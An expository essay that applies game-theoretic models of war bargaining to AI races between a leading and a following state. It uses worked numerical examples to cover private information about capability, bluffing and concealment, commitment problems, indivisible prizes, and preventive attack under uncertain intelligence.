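# Private Information About AI Capabilities and Bargaining Breakdown Between Rival States

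## The two states, the deal and the ways it can fail

Bargaining breakdown occurs when two parties fail to reach an agreement that both would have preferred to what happened instead. Political scientists have studied it mostly in war. For example, two states may fight over a province, both lose soldiers and money, and then sign a settlement they could have reached without fighting. A leading explanation is private information, something one party knows about itself that its rival does not, such as the real strength of its army. Several authors have since applied this reasoning to competition between states in artificial intelligence (AI), where the private information is how far each side has progressed.

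The simplest version has two states, a leader that is ahead in AI capability and a follower that is behind. Both want to be first to transformative AI, which Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, call "powerful AI", meaning systems that outperform humans across most or all cognitive tasks. Other authors use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), or superintelligence for something stronger. Patell and Guest consider the case in which the United States gets there well before anyone else, because a small lead in capable AI may help its owner build the next system faster. Some writers expect such a lead to bring a decisive strategic advantage, the power to get one's way on everything and to keep that power indefinitely. Patell and Guest doubt this is technically possible, since the leader would also have to make retaliation, including nuclear retaliation, bearable. But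 a follower that merely believes in the advantage may be tempted to attack before the leader acquires it.

Besides that risk of conflict, racing wastes money, since both sides pay for the same research. It also risks an accident that would harm both sides, whichever one caused it. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this risk as a chance of common disaster that grows as the more advanced developer gets further ahead of safety work. The developers in the model are profit-seeking firms, though Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

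Whether states are racing is open to dispute. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that they were not, because governments were investing relatively little in frontier systems, talent still moved between countries, and many leading models had openly published weights. It also warns that a state which starts racing gives its rival a reason to do the same. Fudenberg and Koh report that by September 2026 the heads of several American AI firms had voiced support for slowing down, and more than 1,300 computer scientists had asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for a slowdown. These statements are good evidence that firms are racing, but weaker evidence that governments are.

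A sharing deal would spare both states these costs. One state, in the simplest case the follower, gives up or slows its own programme in return for a share of the benefits or of the technology itself.

### Fearon's puzzle and the bargaining range

The political scientist James Fearon gave the problem its standard form in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). He set aside leaders who are irrational or who make others bear the losses from their wars, and asked why leaders who do weigh those losses still fight. Each side expecting to gain more than it loses does not explain war, because if fighting destroys something, there should be a settlement that gives each side what it expects from fighting plus part of what fighting would have destroyed.

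His example is a pot of 100 dollars that two people may keep if they agree on a split. Otherwise each can pay 20 dollars to fight, with an even chance of taking the whole pot. Fighting is worth 30 dollars to each (half of 100, less 20), so every split from 31–69 to 69–31 leaves both better off than a fight.

Fearon wrote about war, but the algebra carries over to an AI race if the winner takes the prize and both sides pay for racing whoever wins. Set the value of the prize at 1. The follower wins the race with probability $p$ and pays a cost $c_F$, so racing is worth $p - c_F$ to it. The leader wins with probability $1 - p$ and pays $c_L$, so racing is worth $1 - p - c_L$. Now let a deal give the follower a share $x$ and leave the leader $1 - x$. The follower prefers the deal when $x > p - c_F$. The leader prefers it when $1 - x > 1 - p - c_L$, which rearranges to $x < p + c_L$. Both prefer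 the deal whenever

$$p - c_F < x < p + c_L.$$

This interval is the bargaining range. With $p = 0.45$ and a cost of 0.05 for each state, it runs from 0.40 to 0.50. A deal that gives the follower 0.45 leaves the leader 0.55, whereas racing would give them 0.40 and 0.50 respectively. The range is as wide as the sum of the two costs, here 0.10, and the balance of strength affects only where it lies.

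A cost of 0.05 is about what each side loses if the race carries a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves nobody with anything. The follower's 0.45 shrinks to 0.405 and the leader's 0.55 to 0.495. Fearon measures costs relative to the stakes, so money spent on chips becomes trivial if the prize is as large as some people expect from transformative AI. If wasted money were the only cost, the bargaining range would be very narrow. But a disaster would destroy the prize itself, so the expected loss from that risk grows in proportion to the prize.

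The result depends on three assumptions. There must be some true probability that one side would win, even if the two sides estimate it differently. Neither side may prefer a fifty-fifty chance at the whole prize to a certain half of it. And the prize must be divisible. Fearon thinks none of these assumptions is demanding for war. The last one is doubtful for technology races. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) argues that a breakthrough may shift power so abruptly that bargaining over "shares of a pie" makes little sense.

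### Hidden strength

Fearon gives three reasons why states fail to reach a deal within the bargaining range. They may have private information and a reason to misrepresent it, they may be unable to commit to a deal, or the stakes may be impossible to divide.

Suppose the follower knows its own chance of winning and the leader does not. The leader thinks the follower's programme is either strong, with a 0.45 probability of winning, or weak, with a 0.25 probability. Game theorists call these two possible versions of the follower its types. With costs of 0.05 for each side, the range runs from 0.40 to 0.50 for the strong type and from 0.20 to 0.30 for the weak type, so no share lies in both ranges.

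Suppose the leader thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the follower is weak, and can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer. An offer of 0.40, or slightly more, satisfies either type and leaves the leader 0.60. An offer of 0.20 satisfies only the weak type. It gives the leader a 60 per cent chance of keeping 0.80 and a 40 per cent chance of a race worth 0.50 to it, an average of 0.68. The leader therefore makes the low offer, and there is a 40 per cent chance that the two states race although a deal existed that both preferred. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calls this the risk-return trade-off. A state that offers less keeps more if the other side accepts, but runs a greater risk of refusal.

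It is an equilibrium for one state to make the low offer, the weak type to accept it and the strong type to reject it. In a Nash equilibrium, neither party can do better by changing only its own plan. A Bayesian equilibrium extends this idea to private information. Each party has a plan for every type it might be, and each plan must be the best one for that type, given how likely the party thinks each of its rival's types is. An equilibrium need not be a good outcome, and there may be more than one. In the Fudenberg and Koh model, both all-out racing and pacing are equilibria when the risk of disaster is intermediate. In pacing, the leading firm holds back so that safety work can catch up.

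The possible equilibria depend on the information structure, which specifies who knows what about whom and when they learn it. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare three information structures for a two-state technology race: neither state knows even its own capability, each knows only its own, or each knows both. In the example above, only the follower knows its strength. If the leader learned it too, the leader would offer just enough for that type of follower to accept, and there would be no race.

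This makes it strange that the follower does not simply reveal how strong it is. Fearon's main point is that a lack of information cannot by itself explain a war, because both sides would gain by sharing what they know. An explanation must also show what stops them. In bargaining, a weak follower would also claim to be strong, so the claim is not credible, and a strong follower may have military reasons to keep quiet.

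The kind of private information affects whether bargaining can guarantee peace. Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, separate private information about preferences, such as how much a state minds the costs of fighting, from private information about capability. If only the costs are secret, a mediator can propose the share $x = p$, which every type prefers to fighting as long as its costs are above zero. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace if strength is secret.

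The running example shows this. A deal certain to avoid the race must give both types the same share, because otherwise the weak type would pose as the strong one. That share must be at least 0.40, which leaves the leader at most 0.60. But racing gives the leader 0.62 on average across the two types, so it would refuse the deal.

The conclusion depends on the costs. If they rise to 0.10 each, the strong type settles for 0.35 and the leader's average value from racing drops to 0.57, so any share between 0.35 and 0.43 suits everyone. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a 2011 result of this form by Fey and Ramsay, that peace is certain only when the joint cost of war is large enough. For AI, this means the prospects of a deal depend as much on how dangerous a state thinks the race is as on who it thinks is ahead.

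### Promises that nobody can enforce

Bargaining can also fail because of a commitment problem, even when neither state has private information. Suppose both know that the follower would win a race today with probability 0.45, and they agree to give it a share of 0.45 if it shuts down its programme. Two years later, the follower has fallen so far behind that its chance of winning a renewed race is 0.10, and the bargaining range runs from 0.05 to 0.15. The leader can then cut the follower's share to just above 0.05, and the follower will accept because it would expect even less from racing. The follower can foresee this, so it may refuse the original deal unless it gets enough up front.

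Fearon describes preventive war between states in the same way. The declining state fears "the peace it will have to accept" once the rival has grown stronger, even if it does not fear an attack.

One can tell the two failures apart by asking whether both states would sign if they knew everything about each other. If so, the obstacle was private information, and if not, it was a commitment problem. Patell and Guest apply nearly this test to fear of an American AI advantage. They treat a conflict as purely informational if complete information about motives and capabilities would prevent it. Where the leading state would have reason to break its word, they argue that something has to change its incentives or options.

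Powell uses the 1930s to show why the distinction matters. Britain was deeply unsure of Hitler's aims and made one concession after another. If uncertainty had been the only obstacle, learning more should have helped the two sides settle. But after the occupation of Czechoslovakia, the British government grew surer of what Hitler wanted and, as a result, readier to fight. The example is evidence against expecting transparency alone to bring agreement between AI rivals. A follower that learns exactly how far ahead the leader is may conclude that it can't trust any promise the leader makes.

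Real disputes usually involve both private information and commitment problems. Fearon thinks that fear of Russia's growing power made Germany much more willing to run risks in 1914, and that private information may explain why the dispute then ended in war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that states racing for superintelligence face both problems, and puts more weight on commitment.

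Fearon found his remaining explanation, indivisible stakes, the least convincing. His example is the dispute over the Spanish throne that set off the Franco-Prussian war. Two princes cannot share a throne, but states can compensate the loser, trade one issue for another, or draw lots. Powell argues that both sides would prefer a fair lottery to a war, but the loser has no reason to honour the result, so indivisibility is really a commitment problem. The same reasoning answers part of the objection by Emery-Xu and colleagues. Two states may be unable to split a decisive advantage, but one can hold it and pay the other, which must then rely on a promise from a state it can no longer threaten.

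### Three things a state may not know about its rival

"Not knowing how far the other side has got" can mean several things, and they cause different trouble.

A state may not know its rival's present capability. Firms release some models and keep others in-house, so the models outsiders can test may lag behind the best that exist. Fudenberg and Koh treat this lag as a fixed delay before a firm's internal progress becomes visible. They find that the delay makes pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A state's present capability is private information in the strict sense, because that state knows it and could, in principle, prove it.

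A state could have a complete inventory of its rival's models and still not know whether the rival is one year or ten from transformative AI. Some of this uncertainty comes from private information, such as an unpublished method or a planned training run. Much of it may be ignorance that both states share, because nobody has built such a system before. Shared ignorance does less harm to bargaining. Fearon, following John Harsanyi, holds that rational parties with the same information should arrive at the same estimate, and two states that agree on the odds can find the bargaining range. The harm comes when their estimates differ, and such estimates strongly influence decisions to attack. Emery-Xu and colleagues report a finding by Bas and Coe, who modelled a strong state watching a weaker one arm. The estimated time until the weaker state finishes predicts preventive war better than the fact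 that it is arming. Emery-Xu and colleagues also note that the United States raced to build the atomic bomb during the Second World War without knowing how far Germany had come. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that the Germans would fail.

The last unknown is whether the rival has slowed down. A rival's conduct can change from month to month, so even a perfect measurement of its capability soon goes out of date. This unknown matters most after the two sides have reached an agreement, because a state is unlikely to keep to a slowdown if it cannot tell whether the other is doing the same. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, and added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing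 to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes both men and models the problem with two firms, each of which learns that the other has stopped only after a random lag. When detection is too slow, racing until disaster strikes becomes an equilibrium, even at levels of risk where each firm would stop if the other did.

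## Bluffing and hiding capability at the bargaining table

Hidden capability can prevent two states from agreeing to a slowdown, before compliance becomes an issue. In the earlier example, the follower's chance of winning a race was either 0.45 or 0.25. Here a strong follower still wins with probability 0.45, but a weak one wins with probability 0.15. Racing still reduces each state's payoff by 0.05. The leader thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the follower is strong, and it can make one take-it-or-leave-it offer.

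### The leader's gamble

A strong follower can get 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40 by racing, so it refuses any lower offer. A weak follower can get only 0.10. The leader therefore has two offers to consider, 0.10 and 0.40. An offer above 0.40 gives away more than either type requires, and an offer between 0.10 and 0.40 gives a weak follower more than it requires while a strong one still races.

If the leader offers 0.40, both types of follower accept and the leader keeps 0.60. If it offers 0.10, a weak follower accepts and the leader keeps 0.90, but a strong follower refuses, and the race that follows is worth 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 to the leader. The follower is weak with probability 0.6, so the low offer is worth 0.6 × 0.90 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.74 to the leader on average. This is more than 0.60, so the leader makes the low offer and the two states race 40 per cent of the time.

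The race wastes 0.10 whenever it happens, or 0.04 on average. The leader tolerates this because the gamble leaves a weak follower with 0.10 instead of the 0.40 it would have received from the generous offer. That saves the leader 0.30 in 60 per cent of cases, or 0.18 on average. Subtracting the 0.04 of waste gives 0.14, the difference between 0.74 and 0.60.

The same accounting shows when the leader stops gambling. The low offer gains it 0.30 if the follower is weak and loses it 0.10 if the follower is strong. Write $q$ for the chance that the follower is strong, and $p_s$ and $p_w$ for the strong and weak types' chances of winning. The leader gambles when

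$$q < \frac{p_s - p_w}{(p_s - p_w) + c_F + c_L} = \frac{0.30}{0.30 + 0.10} = 0.75.$$

So the leader makes the low offer even when it thinks the follower is probably strong, as long as it is less than 75 per cent sure.

The leader does not need perfect intelligence to change its mind. If it could rule out a very weak follower, so that the two types' chances were 0.45 and 0.40, the threshold would drop to a third and the leader would make the generous offer at its present estimate of 40 per cent. A more costly race has the same effect. If racing cost each state 0.20, a strong follower would settle for 0.25, leaving the leader 0.75. A weak follower would accept an offer of zero, but making that offer would bring the leader only 0.74 on average.

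Real negotiators can make a better offer after a refusal, which the example rules out. This helps less than one might expect, because a weak follower would also refuse if refusing brought a better offer.

### Why saying so does not help

A weak follower would also claim to be strong, since in this example the leader would raise its offer from 0.10 to 0.40 if it believed the claim. The leader therefore ignores such claims, even true ones.

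Slantchev (2010), in *Feigning Weakness*, gives the general condition for a claim of strength to be believed. The strong side has to do something so costly or risky that a weak side could not gain by copying it, even if the copy fooled the rival. In the example, the signal has to cost a weak follower more than 0.30.

A strong follower, however, gains little by signalling its strength. If the leader dictates the terms, it offers a follower it knows to be strong 0.40, which that follower could get by racing. Even if the two states split the savings evenly, the follower gets 0.45, a gain of 0.05. A weak follower would give up as much as 0.30 to pass as strong, while a strong one would give up at most 0.05 to prove its strength. A signal can therefore work only if sending it reduces a weak follower's payoff by at least six times as much as a strong one's. Announcing a huge budget fails this test.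 Showing the leader a finished system may pass it, because a strong programme already has the system and a weak one would have to build it first.

Slantchev lists several signals that political scientists have studied. A government can make public statements that would damage it politically at home if it backed down, stake its reputation abroad, or let a crisis become dangerous enough that war might start by accident. These signals show willingness to fight better than they show strength. For example, a president who would lose office by giving in has shown that he will race, but his rival still doesn't know whether he would win.

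Moving troops is different because it also changes who would win. In earlier work, Slantchev found that this lets a strong state get better terms without running higher risks, because the expense discourages bluffers and the stronger army makes the rival more willing to concede. A large data centre probably works the same way in an AI race, since it is expensive and raises its owner's chance of winning. Outsiders can also see it, but *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* points out that satellites reveal roughly how much computing a rival has and much less about the algorithms running on it.

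Sometimes a strong side can easily prove its strength. Fey and Ramsay summarise the usual view that states with reasons to misrepresent their private information cannot credibly signal it without going to war. *Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) gives a counterexample from the American Civil War. In September 1862 a Confederate army of about 24,000 surrounded the Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, and demanded its surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, had already heard several such demands and had fought off an attack, so he had no reason to believe this one. He asked to see the army. A Confederate general rode along the lines with him while he counted the guns, and Wilder surrendered.

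Wilder needed to know how many guns he faced, and he could see them. A rival cannot inspect an AI programme in quite the same way. A demonstration of an AI system shows the minimum the programme can do, but not how far it has advanced beyond that or how many copies of the system its owner could run.

The Confederates also lost nothing by showing their guns, because Wilder was too badly outnumbered to use what he learned. An AI programme whose advantage is a new training method would give that method to its rival by showing it.

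### Reasons to hide

Lindsey's main argument is that strong states may keep quiet even when they could prove their strength for free. In the usual models, information changes only what the other side will concede, but in Lindsey's it also changes how well the other side fights. One state has a second plan of attack whose quality only it knows, and its opponent does best by preparing for the plan the state will use. If the state reveals how good the second plan is, the two settle peacefully, but if it keeps the secret and fights, the opponent may prepare for the wrong plan.

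A strong follower hides its strength when its rival's ignorance adds more to its chance of winning than it would gain by avoiding the race. In the running example, suppose a strong follower wins with probability 0.55 against a leader that doesn't know about its new training method, but with probability 0.45 against a leader that knows and can respond by copying the method or cutting off its supply of chips. Racing costs each side 0.05, so racing in secret is worth 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50 to the follower. Disclosing and evenly splitting the savings from not racing gives it 0.45. It therefore hides its strength and races, although disclosure would have led to a deal. The leader's ignorance adds 0.10 to the follower's chance of winning, while avoiding the race would gain it only 0.05. If racing cost each side 0.20, the follower would do better to disclose.

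Weak states also hide their capabilities. Before invading Sicily in 1943, the Allies tried to make the Germans expect an attack on Greece, though they had no army to carry one out. Lindsey treats the Allies as the weak type because they had no second plan as good as Sicily. The deception still drew some German forces away. In Lindsey's model, war can also follow when a state overestimates its opponent, because the opponent can gain more from misplaced defences than from the extra concessions it would win by being feared. Since weak and strong types both fight, willingness to fight doesn't prove that a state is strong.

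Slantchev's puzzle is why China hid its troops as it entered the Korean War. In the autumn of 1950, American-led United Nations forces were advancing into North Korea, and China wanted them to stop. By the standard logic of signalling, China should have massed its troops in the open. Instead it moved more than 300,000 soldiers in secret, marching by night and hiding by day. In late November American commanders still estimated that they faced at most about 70,000 Chinese "volunteers", while their own side had more than 440,000 troops. General Douglas MacArthur launched an offensive meant to end the war by Christmas, and the Chinese counter-attack defeated it. Hiding its troops gave China tactical surprise, but also meant giving up its best chance of preventing the fight.

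In Slantchev's model, one side makes a demand, and its opponent can accept it or refuse and go to war. An opponent that refuses can also pay to mobilise more forces. In a made-up example, a strong side wins with probability 0.60 if the opponent has not mobilised and 0.40 if it has. For a weak side, the probabilities are 0.30 and 0.25. Mobilising costs the opponent 0.10, so it is worth doing against a strong side, whose chance of winning falls by 0.20, but not against a weak one, whose chance falls by 0.05. The opponent mobilises only if it thinks the chance that it faces a strong side is above one third. A strong side therefore sometimes makes the modest demand that a weak one would make. It gets a worse deal if the opponent accepts, but a better chance of winning the war if the opponent refuses.

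Korea isn't a pure case of this because, as Slantchev notes, the Chinese also feared that American air power would destroy their troops before they reached the front. They therefore had reason to hide their troops regardless of what they expected from the negotiations. Lindsey adds that the strong side in Slantchev's model has no easy way to prove its strength, and that the risk of war in the model would disappear if it did. Lindsey's own argument is more worrying for AI because it holds even if a state can prove its strength.

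Some reasons for secrecy have little to do with tactics. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) finds that the threat of preventive war deters a state from investing in a large shift of power when its rival can see the investment perfectly. When the investment can go undetected, the state may try to present its rival with a completed shift. A follower close to a breakthrough may therefore hide it for fear of attack, while a leader may hide its lead to avoid provoking the follower into speeding up. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that secrecy has also become a competitive asset for AI companies, and that governments increasingly treat the disclosure of model designs, training data and weights as a security risk.

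A state benefits from exaggerating its AI capability when it expects to settle, or when it fears an attack that a show of strength would deter. This works only if its rival can't check the claim and would rather concede than speed up its own AI development. A state benefits from hiding capability when it expects to race or fight anyway, or when its rival could cancel the advantage by learning of it. The same state can do both, for example, publicising its best test scores while concealing how it achieved them. This makes a rival's behaviour hard to interpret. A follower that says little about its AI may have little to show, or it may be closer to the leader than others think.

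### Spending that reveals strength, and spending in secret

States also learn about each other by watching what the other side builds. Kydd (2000), in *Arms Races and Arms Control*, models an arms race as a way of settling a dispute about who is stronger. As Arlt (2018) describes the game in *Arms Races and the Onset of War*, two states first bargain over something they can divide. Each then spends part of its income on arms, which leaves less for consumption. They bargain again, and finally each decides whether to attack.

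The second state doesn't know whether the first state's income is high or low. A poor state is content to keep what it has, while a rich one can afford enough arms to demand more. Both types make a demand in the first round, because a poor state would also like more. If the second state is trusting, it gives in, and a poor state's bluff succeeds. If it is sceptical, it refuses. A rich state then arms heavily and gets a better deal in the second round, while a poor one arms only enough to defend what it already has.

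War never occurs in this model. By the second round of bargaining, each state's spending has revealed how rich it is, so both know where the bargaining range lies. Kydd concludes that arms races may make war less likely because they reduce uncertainty about relative power. He also thinks the model supports a common complaint about arms control, that it is hardest to achieve when states need it most, in disputes with a lot of uncertainty.

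This result is fairly comforting, but it would be a mistake to apply it directly to AI. Kydd's arms race costs only money. If an AI race also carries a risk of disaster, running the race to find out who is stronger could destroy what the two states were bargaining over. The result also depends on each state seeing what the other has built, and with AI, states can see some of the spending but little of what it has achieved.

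Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise Kydd differently, as showing that states arm in private to get better terms when others think they are weak. In Arlt's account of the game, arming is visible and reveals the hidden income. A 2008 model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori does centre on secret arming. Emery-Xu and colleagues report its conclusion that states prefer to keep their capabilities private to get better bargains, even when this raises the risk of war.

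Here the two states need not start with any secrets, because their own incentives create them. In a small version of the running example, the follower is known to start out weak, but it can secretly spend 0.10 to become strong, which raises its chance of winning from 0.15 to 0.45. If the leader is sure that the follower has spent the 0.10, it offers 0.40, and the follower would have done better to save the 0.10 and take the same offer. If the leader is sure that the follower has not spent it, the leader offers 0.10, and the follower does better by spending, refusing the offer and racing, which leaves it with 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

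In equilibrium, the leader can't be certain whether the follower has spent the money. The follower spends it with probability 0.75, which makes the leader indifferent between its two offers. The leader makes the generous offer two thirds of the time, which makes the follower indifferent between spending and saving. A race breaks out when a strong follower receives the low offer, which happens with probability 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.25, even though neither state began with private information.

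The follower gains nothing from this on average. It ends up with 0.30, the same as if the leader could watch it spend the money and then offered 0.40. But once the leader expects it to be strong, a follower that has saved the money wants to hide that it did. It is difficult to get states to the point where they can reveal their capabilities perfectly, but Lindsey notes that if they can, the outcome in Meirowitz and Sartori's model is peaceful.

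### The missile gap

The Soviet Union famously pretended to be stronger than it was during the Cold War. According to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, it reportedly had the same fighter planes fly past at air shows, loop round beyond the horizon and fly past again. It exaggerated its missile strength on a much larger scale.

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a version of its first intercontinental missile. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, later boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. In the late 1950s American intelligence estimates allowed for as many as 500 Soviet intercontinental missiles within a few years, and John F. Kennedy made the supposed "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. After satellite photographs began to arrive, a National Intelligence Estimate of September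 1961 put the Soviet force at 10 to 25 launchers. The true number was about four, and the United States had about 40.

The episode fits the theory of overclaiming in two ways. The weaker side made the boasts, as the example predicts, and it made them when its rival had no reliable way of counting. Sputnik also shows the limits of a demonstration. It was a genuine and very expensive signal that Soviet engineers could build a rocket of that size, but it did not show how many they had built, so Americans guessed. An impressive AI demonstration could similarly mislead observers about how widely a state can use the system.

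It fits the results of the bluff less well. Khrushchev's main demand in those years was that the Western powers leave West Berlin, and they stayed. The United States also responded to the supposed gap by building missiles faster, so the bluff left the Soviet Union further behind. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defence, publicly described American nuclear superiority, and Khrushchev's boasts lost most of their value.

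Khrushchev wasn't the only source of the error. The American air force, which stood to gain from a larger missile programme, produced higher estimates than other agencies, and Kennedy had an election to win. The case is good evidence that weak states overclaim when nobody can check, but not that hidden strength causes breakdown, because the side with something to hide was weak and the two countries did not go to war. Korea is the closer match for that claim, since a strong state hid its strength and the other side acted as if that state were weak.

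### If the prize cannot be split

All these examples assume the states can divide what is at stake, but Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that a technology race offers nothing to divide. They cite Vladimir Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. If he is right, an offer of 0.40 has no meaning, and the negotiation in the screening example could not take place.

One reply comes from their own model, in which a state that wins the race and uses the technology safely gets 1. A disaster gives both states 0. If the rival wins and uses the technology safely, the loser gets $1 - \eta$, where $\eta$ is enmity, or how much worse off a state is when its rival succeeds instead. So even in a race with a single winner, the loser gets something if the winner uses the technology safely, unless the loser thinks the rival's success is as bad as disaster.

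This matters because a race is dangerous for both sides. Let $s$ be the probability that the winner avoids disaster, and hold it fixed for simplicity, although states choose it for themselves in the model. A state that wins with probability $p$ then expects

$$s\,[\,p + (1-\eta)(1-p)\,] = s\,[\,1 - \eta(1-p)\,].$$

Suppose two equal states have an enmity of 0.5 and face a 40 per cent chance of disaster if they race. Racing is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 to each. If they agree that only one of them will build the technology, and it does so with no risk of disaster, the builder gets 1 and the other gets 0.5. Both do better than they would by racing, even though they divide nothing.

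With enmity of 0.9 the same deal fails, because racing is worth 0.33 to each state and the one that stays out gets only 0.10. The two now need a way to compensate the loser. *The Causes of War*, a set of university lecture notes, lists shared control and side payments as ways round an indivisible prize. A payment worth 0.23 would bring the loser up to 0.33 and leave the builder 0.77. It could be revenue or access to the technology, both of which states can divide even when only one controls the system. Tossing a coin to decide who builds would also be worth 0.55 to each, if the loser accepted the result.

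A payment still depends on a promise that nobody can enforce, and it doesn't remove the problem of hidden strength. In the earlier example, a leader faces a follower with either a 0.45 or a 0.15 chance of winning. If enmity stays at 0.9, the leader is the one that builds, and a race carries a 40 per cent chance of disaster, a strong follower needs a payment of about 0.20 to stay out and a weak one needs about 0.04. The leader still doesn't know which type it faces, and it can still gamble that the follower is weak and offer the smaller payment.

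This time the leader prefers not to gamble. The safe offer of 0.20 leaves it 0.80 for certain, while the smaller payment brings it 0.72 on average, because a race against a strong follower is now worth only 0.36 to it. If the chance of disaster were 10 per cent, the two payments would rise to 0.35 and 0.11, and the leader would again do better by gambling, with 0.75 on average against 0.65 from the safe offer. With these numbers, the leader switches to the safe offer once the chance of disaster passes about 27 per cent. A leader that thinks the race is fairly safe would still gamble, whatever the true risk is.

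## Misjudging how close a rival is, and the decision to attack first

A state that expects a rival to pull ahead can also attack the rival's programme before that happens. *Against racing to AGI* counts preventive war among the risks of an AI race, and considers it especially plausible if the likely winner cannot credibly promise not to dominate everyone else. The state has only incomplete evidence of how close its rival is, so it can attack a programme that is still years from success, or wait for better evidence until the rival has finished.

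### False alarms and missed warnings

Suppose a state thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival is close to transformative AI. Its intelligence service warns it 80 per cent of the time if the rival is close and 10 per cent of the time if it is not. In 1,000 such situations, the rival is close in 200, which produce 160 warnings, and not close in 800, which produce 80. A warning is therefore right two thirds of the time. If the service raised false alarms 30 per cent of the time, a warning would be right only 40 per cent of the time.

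Whether the state should then attack depends on how bad each mistake is. If missing a real threat is $r$ times as bad as a needless attack, attacking is worthwhile when the probability that the rival is close exceeds $1/(1+r)$. A state that considers the mistakes equally bad has a threshold of 50 per cent, so it attacks after a warning from the better service but not after one from the worse. If it considers a miss twice as bad, the threshold falls to about 33 per cent. It then attacks after a warning from either service, and 60 per cent of the attacks prompted by the worse one are needless.

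When the better service gives no warning, there is still a 5 per cent chance that the rival is close (40 cases out of 760). A state that thinks a miss is more than 18 times as bad as a needless attack will therefore attack with or without a warning. A state might well think this if it expects the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage. Fewer false alarms would not restrain it, because the danger comes from the 20 per cent of real threats that the service misses. If the service missed only 1 per cent, the state would not attack without a warning unless it thought a miss was more than 360 times as bad.

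### How long a state will wait

This calculation treats the decision as a single choice, but a state can usually wait and reassess. *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (Bas and Coe, 2016) models this situation with a nuclear-armed state that watches a rival without nuclear weapons. In each period, the nuclear state either attacks, which ends the game in a destructive war, or offers a division of whatever the two are disputing. If the rival accepts, it can invest in a bomb.

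The rival has to clear two hurdles, such as enriching uranium and then building a working weapon. In each period it clears the early hurdle with probability $\varepsilon$ and the late one with probability $\lambda$, and it can clear both in the same period. Everyone learns immediately when it has a bomb. Until then, in each period the watching state learns with probability $\sigma$ which hurdle the rival has reached, and otherwise learns nothing about its progress. Without an agreement the rival always invests, because a bomb would bring it larger concessions.

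Let $p$ be the watching state's chance of winning a war now and $p_n$ its chance once the rival has a bomb. War costs the two states $c_A$ and $c_B$ per period, and $\delta$ is the weight they put on the next period relative to this one. If the watching state knows that only the late hurdle remains, it attacks when

$$\frac{\delta\lambda}{1-\delta}\,\big[(p-p_n)-(c_A+c_B)\big] > 1-p+c_A.$$

The left side is the chance that the rival finishes its bomb in this period, multiplied by the lasting loss from that bomb after subtracting the costs of war that peace would save. The right side is the most the watching state can gain from one more period of peace.

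With $p = 0.8$, $p_n = 0.5$, costs of 0.05 each, $\delta = 0.95$ and periods of a year, the watching state attacks if $\lambda$ is above 0.066, meaning it expects the rival to finish within about 15 years. If $\lambda = 0.1$, it attacks a rival that faces only the late hurdle. It does not attack a rival that still faces both, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$, because that rival has only a 3 per cent chance of finishing this year. The rival is trying to build a bomb in both cases, so the watching state's decision depends on how close it estimates the rival to be.

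This estimate changes even when no intelligence arrives. The probability that the rival has cleared the early hurdle rises to 28 per cent one year after it starts, 47 per cent after two and 60 per cent after three. A state with no intelligence attacks after three years, when there is still a 40 per cent chance that the programme is at the early stage. Bas and Coe call an attack at that stage a "mistaken" war, in which the attacker is right that the rival wants a bomb but wrong about how far it has got.

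Solving the model with these numbers for different values of $\sigma$ gives the following outcomes.

| Chance per year of learning the rival's stage | Years without news before attacking | Rival gets the bomb | Attack on a late-stage programme | Attack on an early-stage programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 14% | 52% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 14% | 67% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 16% | 81% | 3% |
| 1 | never without news | 10% | 90% | 0% |

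Better intelligence nearly eliminates mistaken wars. But it also makes the watching state more patient, and each reassuring report gives the rival more time. As intelligence improves, the chance that the rival gets a bomb therefore rises slightly before it falls. Bas and Coe find more generally that improving poor monitoring can encourage proliferation, and that a faster programme can make the rival less likely to succeed because the watching state attacks sooner.

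The assumption that a rival's success will be visible carries over badly to AI. A nuclear test would reveal it, so the absence of a test is evidence that the rival has not finished. If the late hurdle is easy, with $\lambda = 0.5$, the watching state never puts the probability that its rival has cleared the early hurdle above 43 per cent, however long it sees no test. This is because a rival that had got that far would probably have tested a bomb by then. A state could keep a finished AI system secret, so the watching state would lose this reassurance. With the same numbers, the probability that the rival has cleared at least the early hurdle would reach 83 per cent after five years.

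In the model, the watching state is the stronger one and already has the weapon, but in an AI race the follower is the more likely attacker. If the follower would win a war with probability 0.45 now and 0.05 after the leader's breakthrough, then under the same condition it attacks when it expects the breakthrough within nine or ten years, compared with 15 years for the stronger state. The follower's limit is shorter because it gains less by fighting, even though it has more to lose by waiting.

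*Peaceful Uncertainty*, a paper on wars caused by shifts in power, argues that such reasoning leads to war less often than earlier models predict, because those models leave out how states continually revise their estimates of a shift and allow for error. In Bas and Coe's model, states do revise their estimates, but they know the exact odds of clearing each hurdle. A state unsure of those odds might wait longer to attack, or attack sooner if it greatly fears acting too late.

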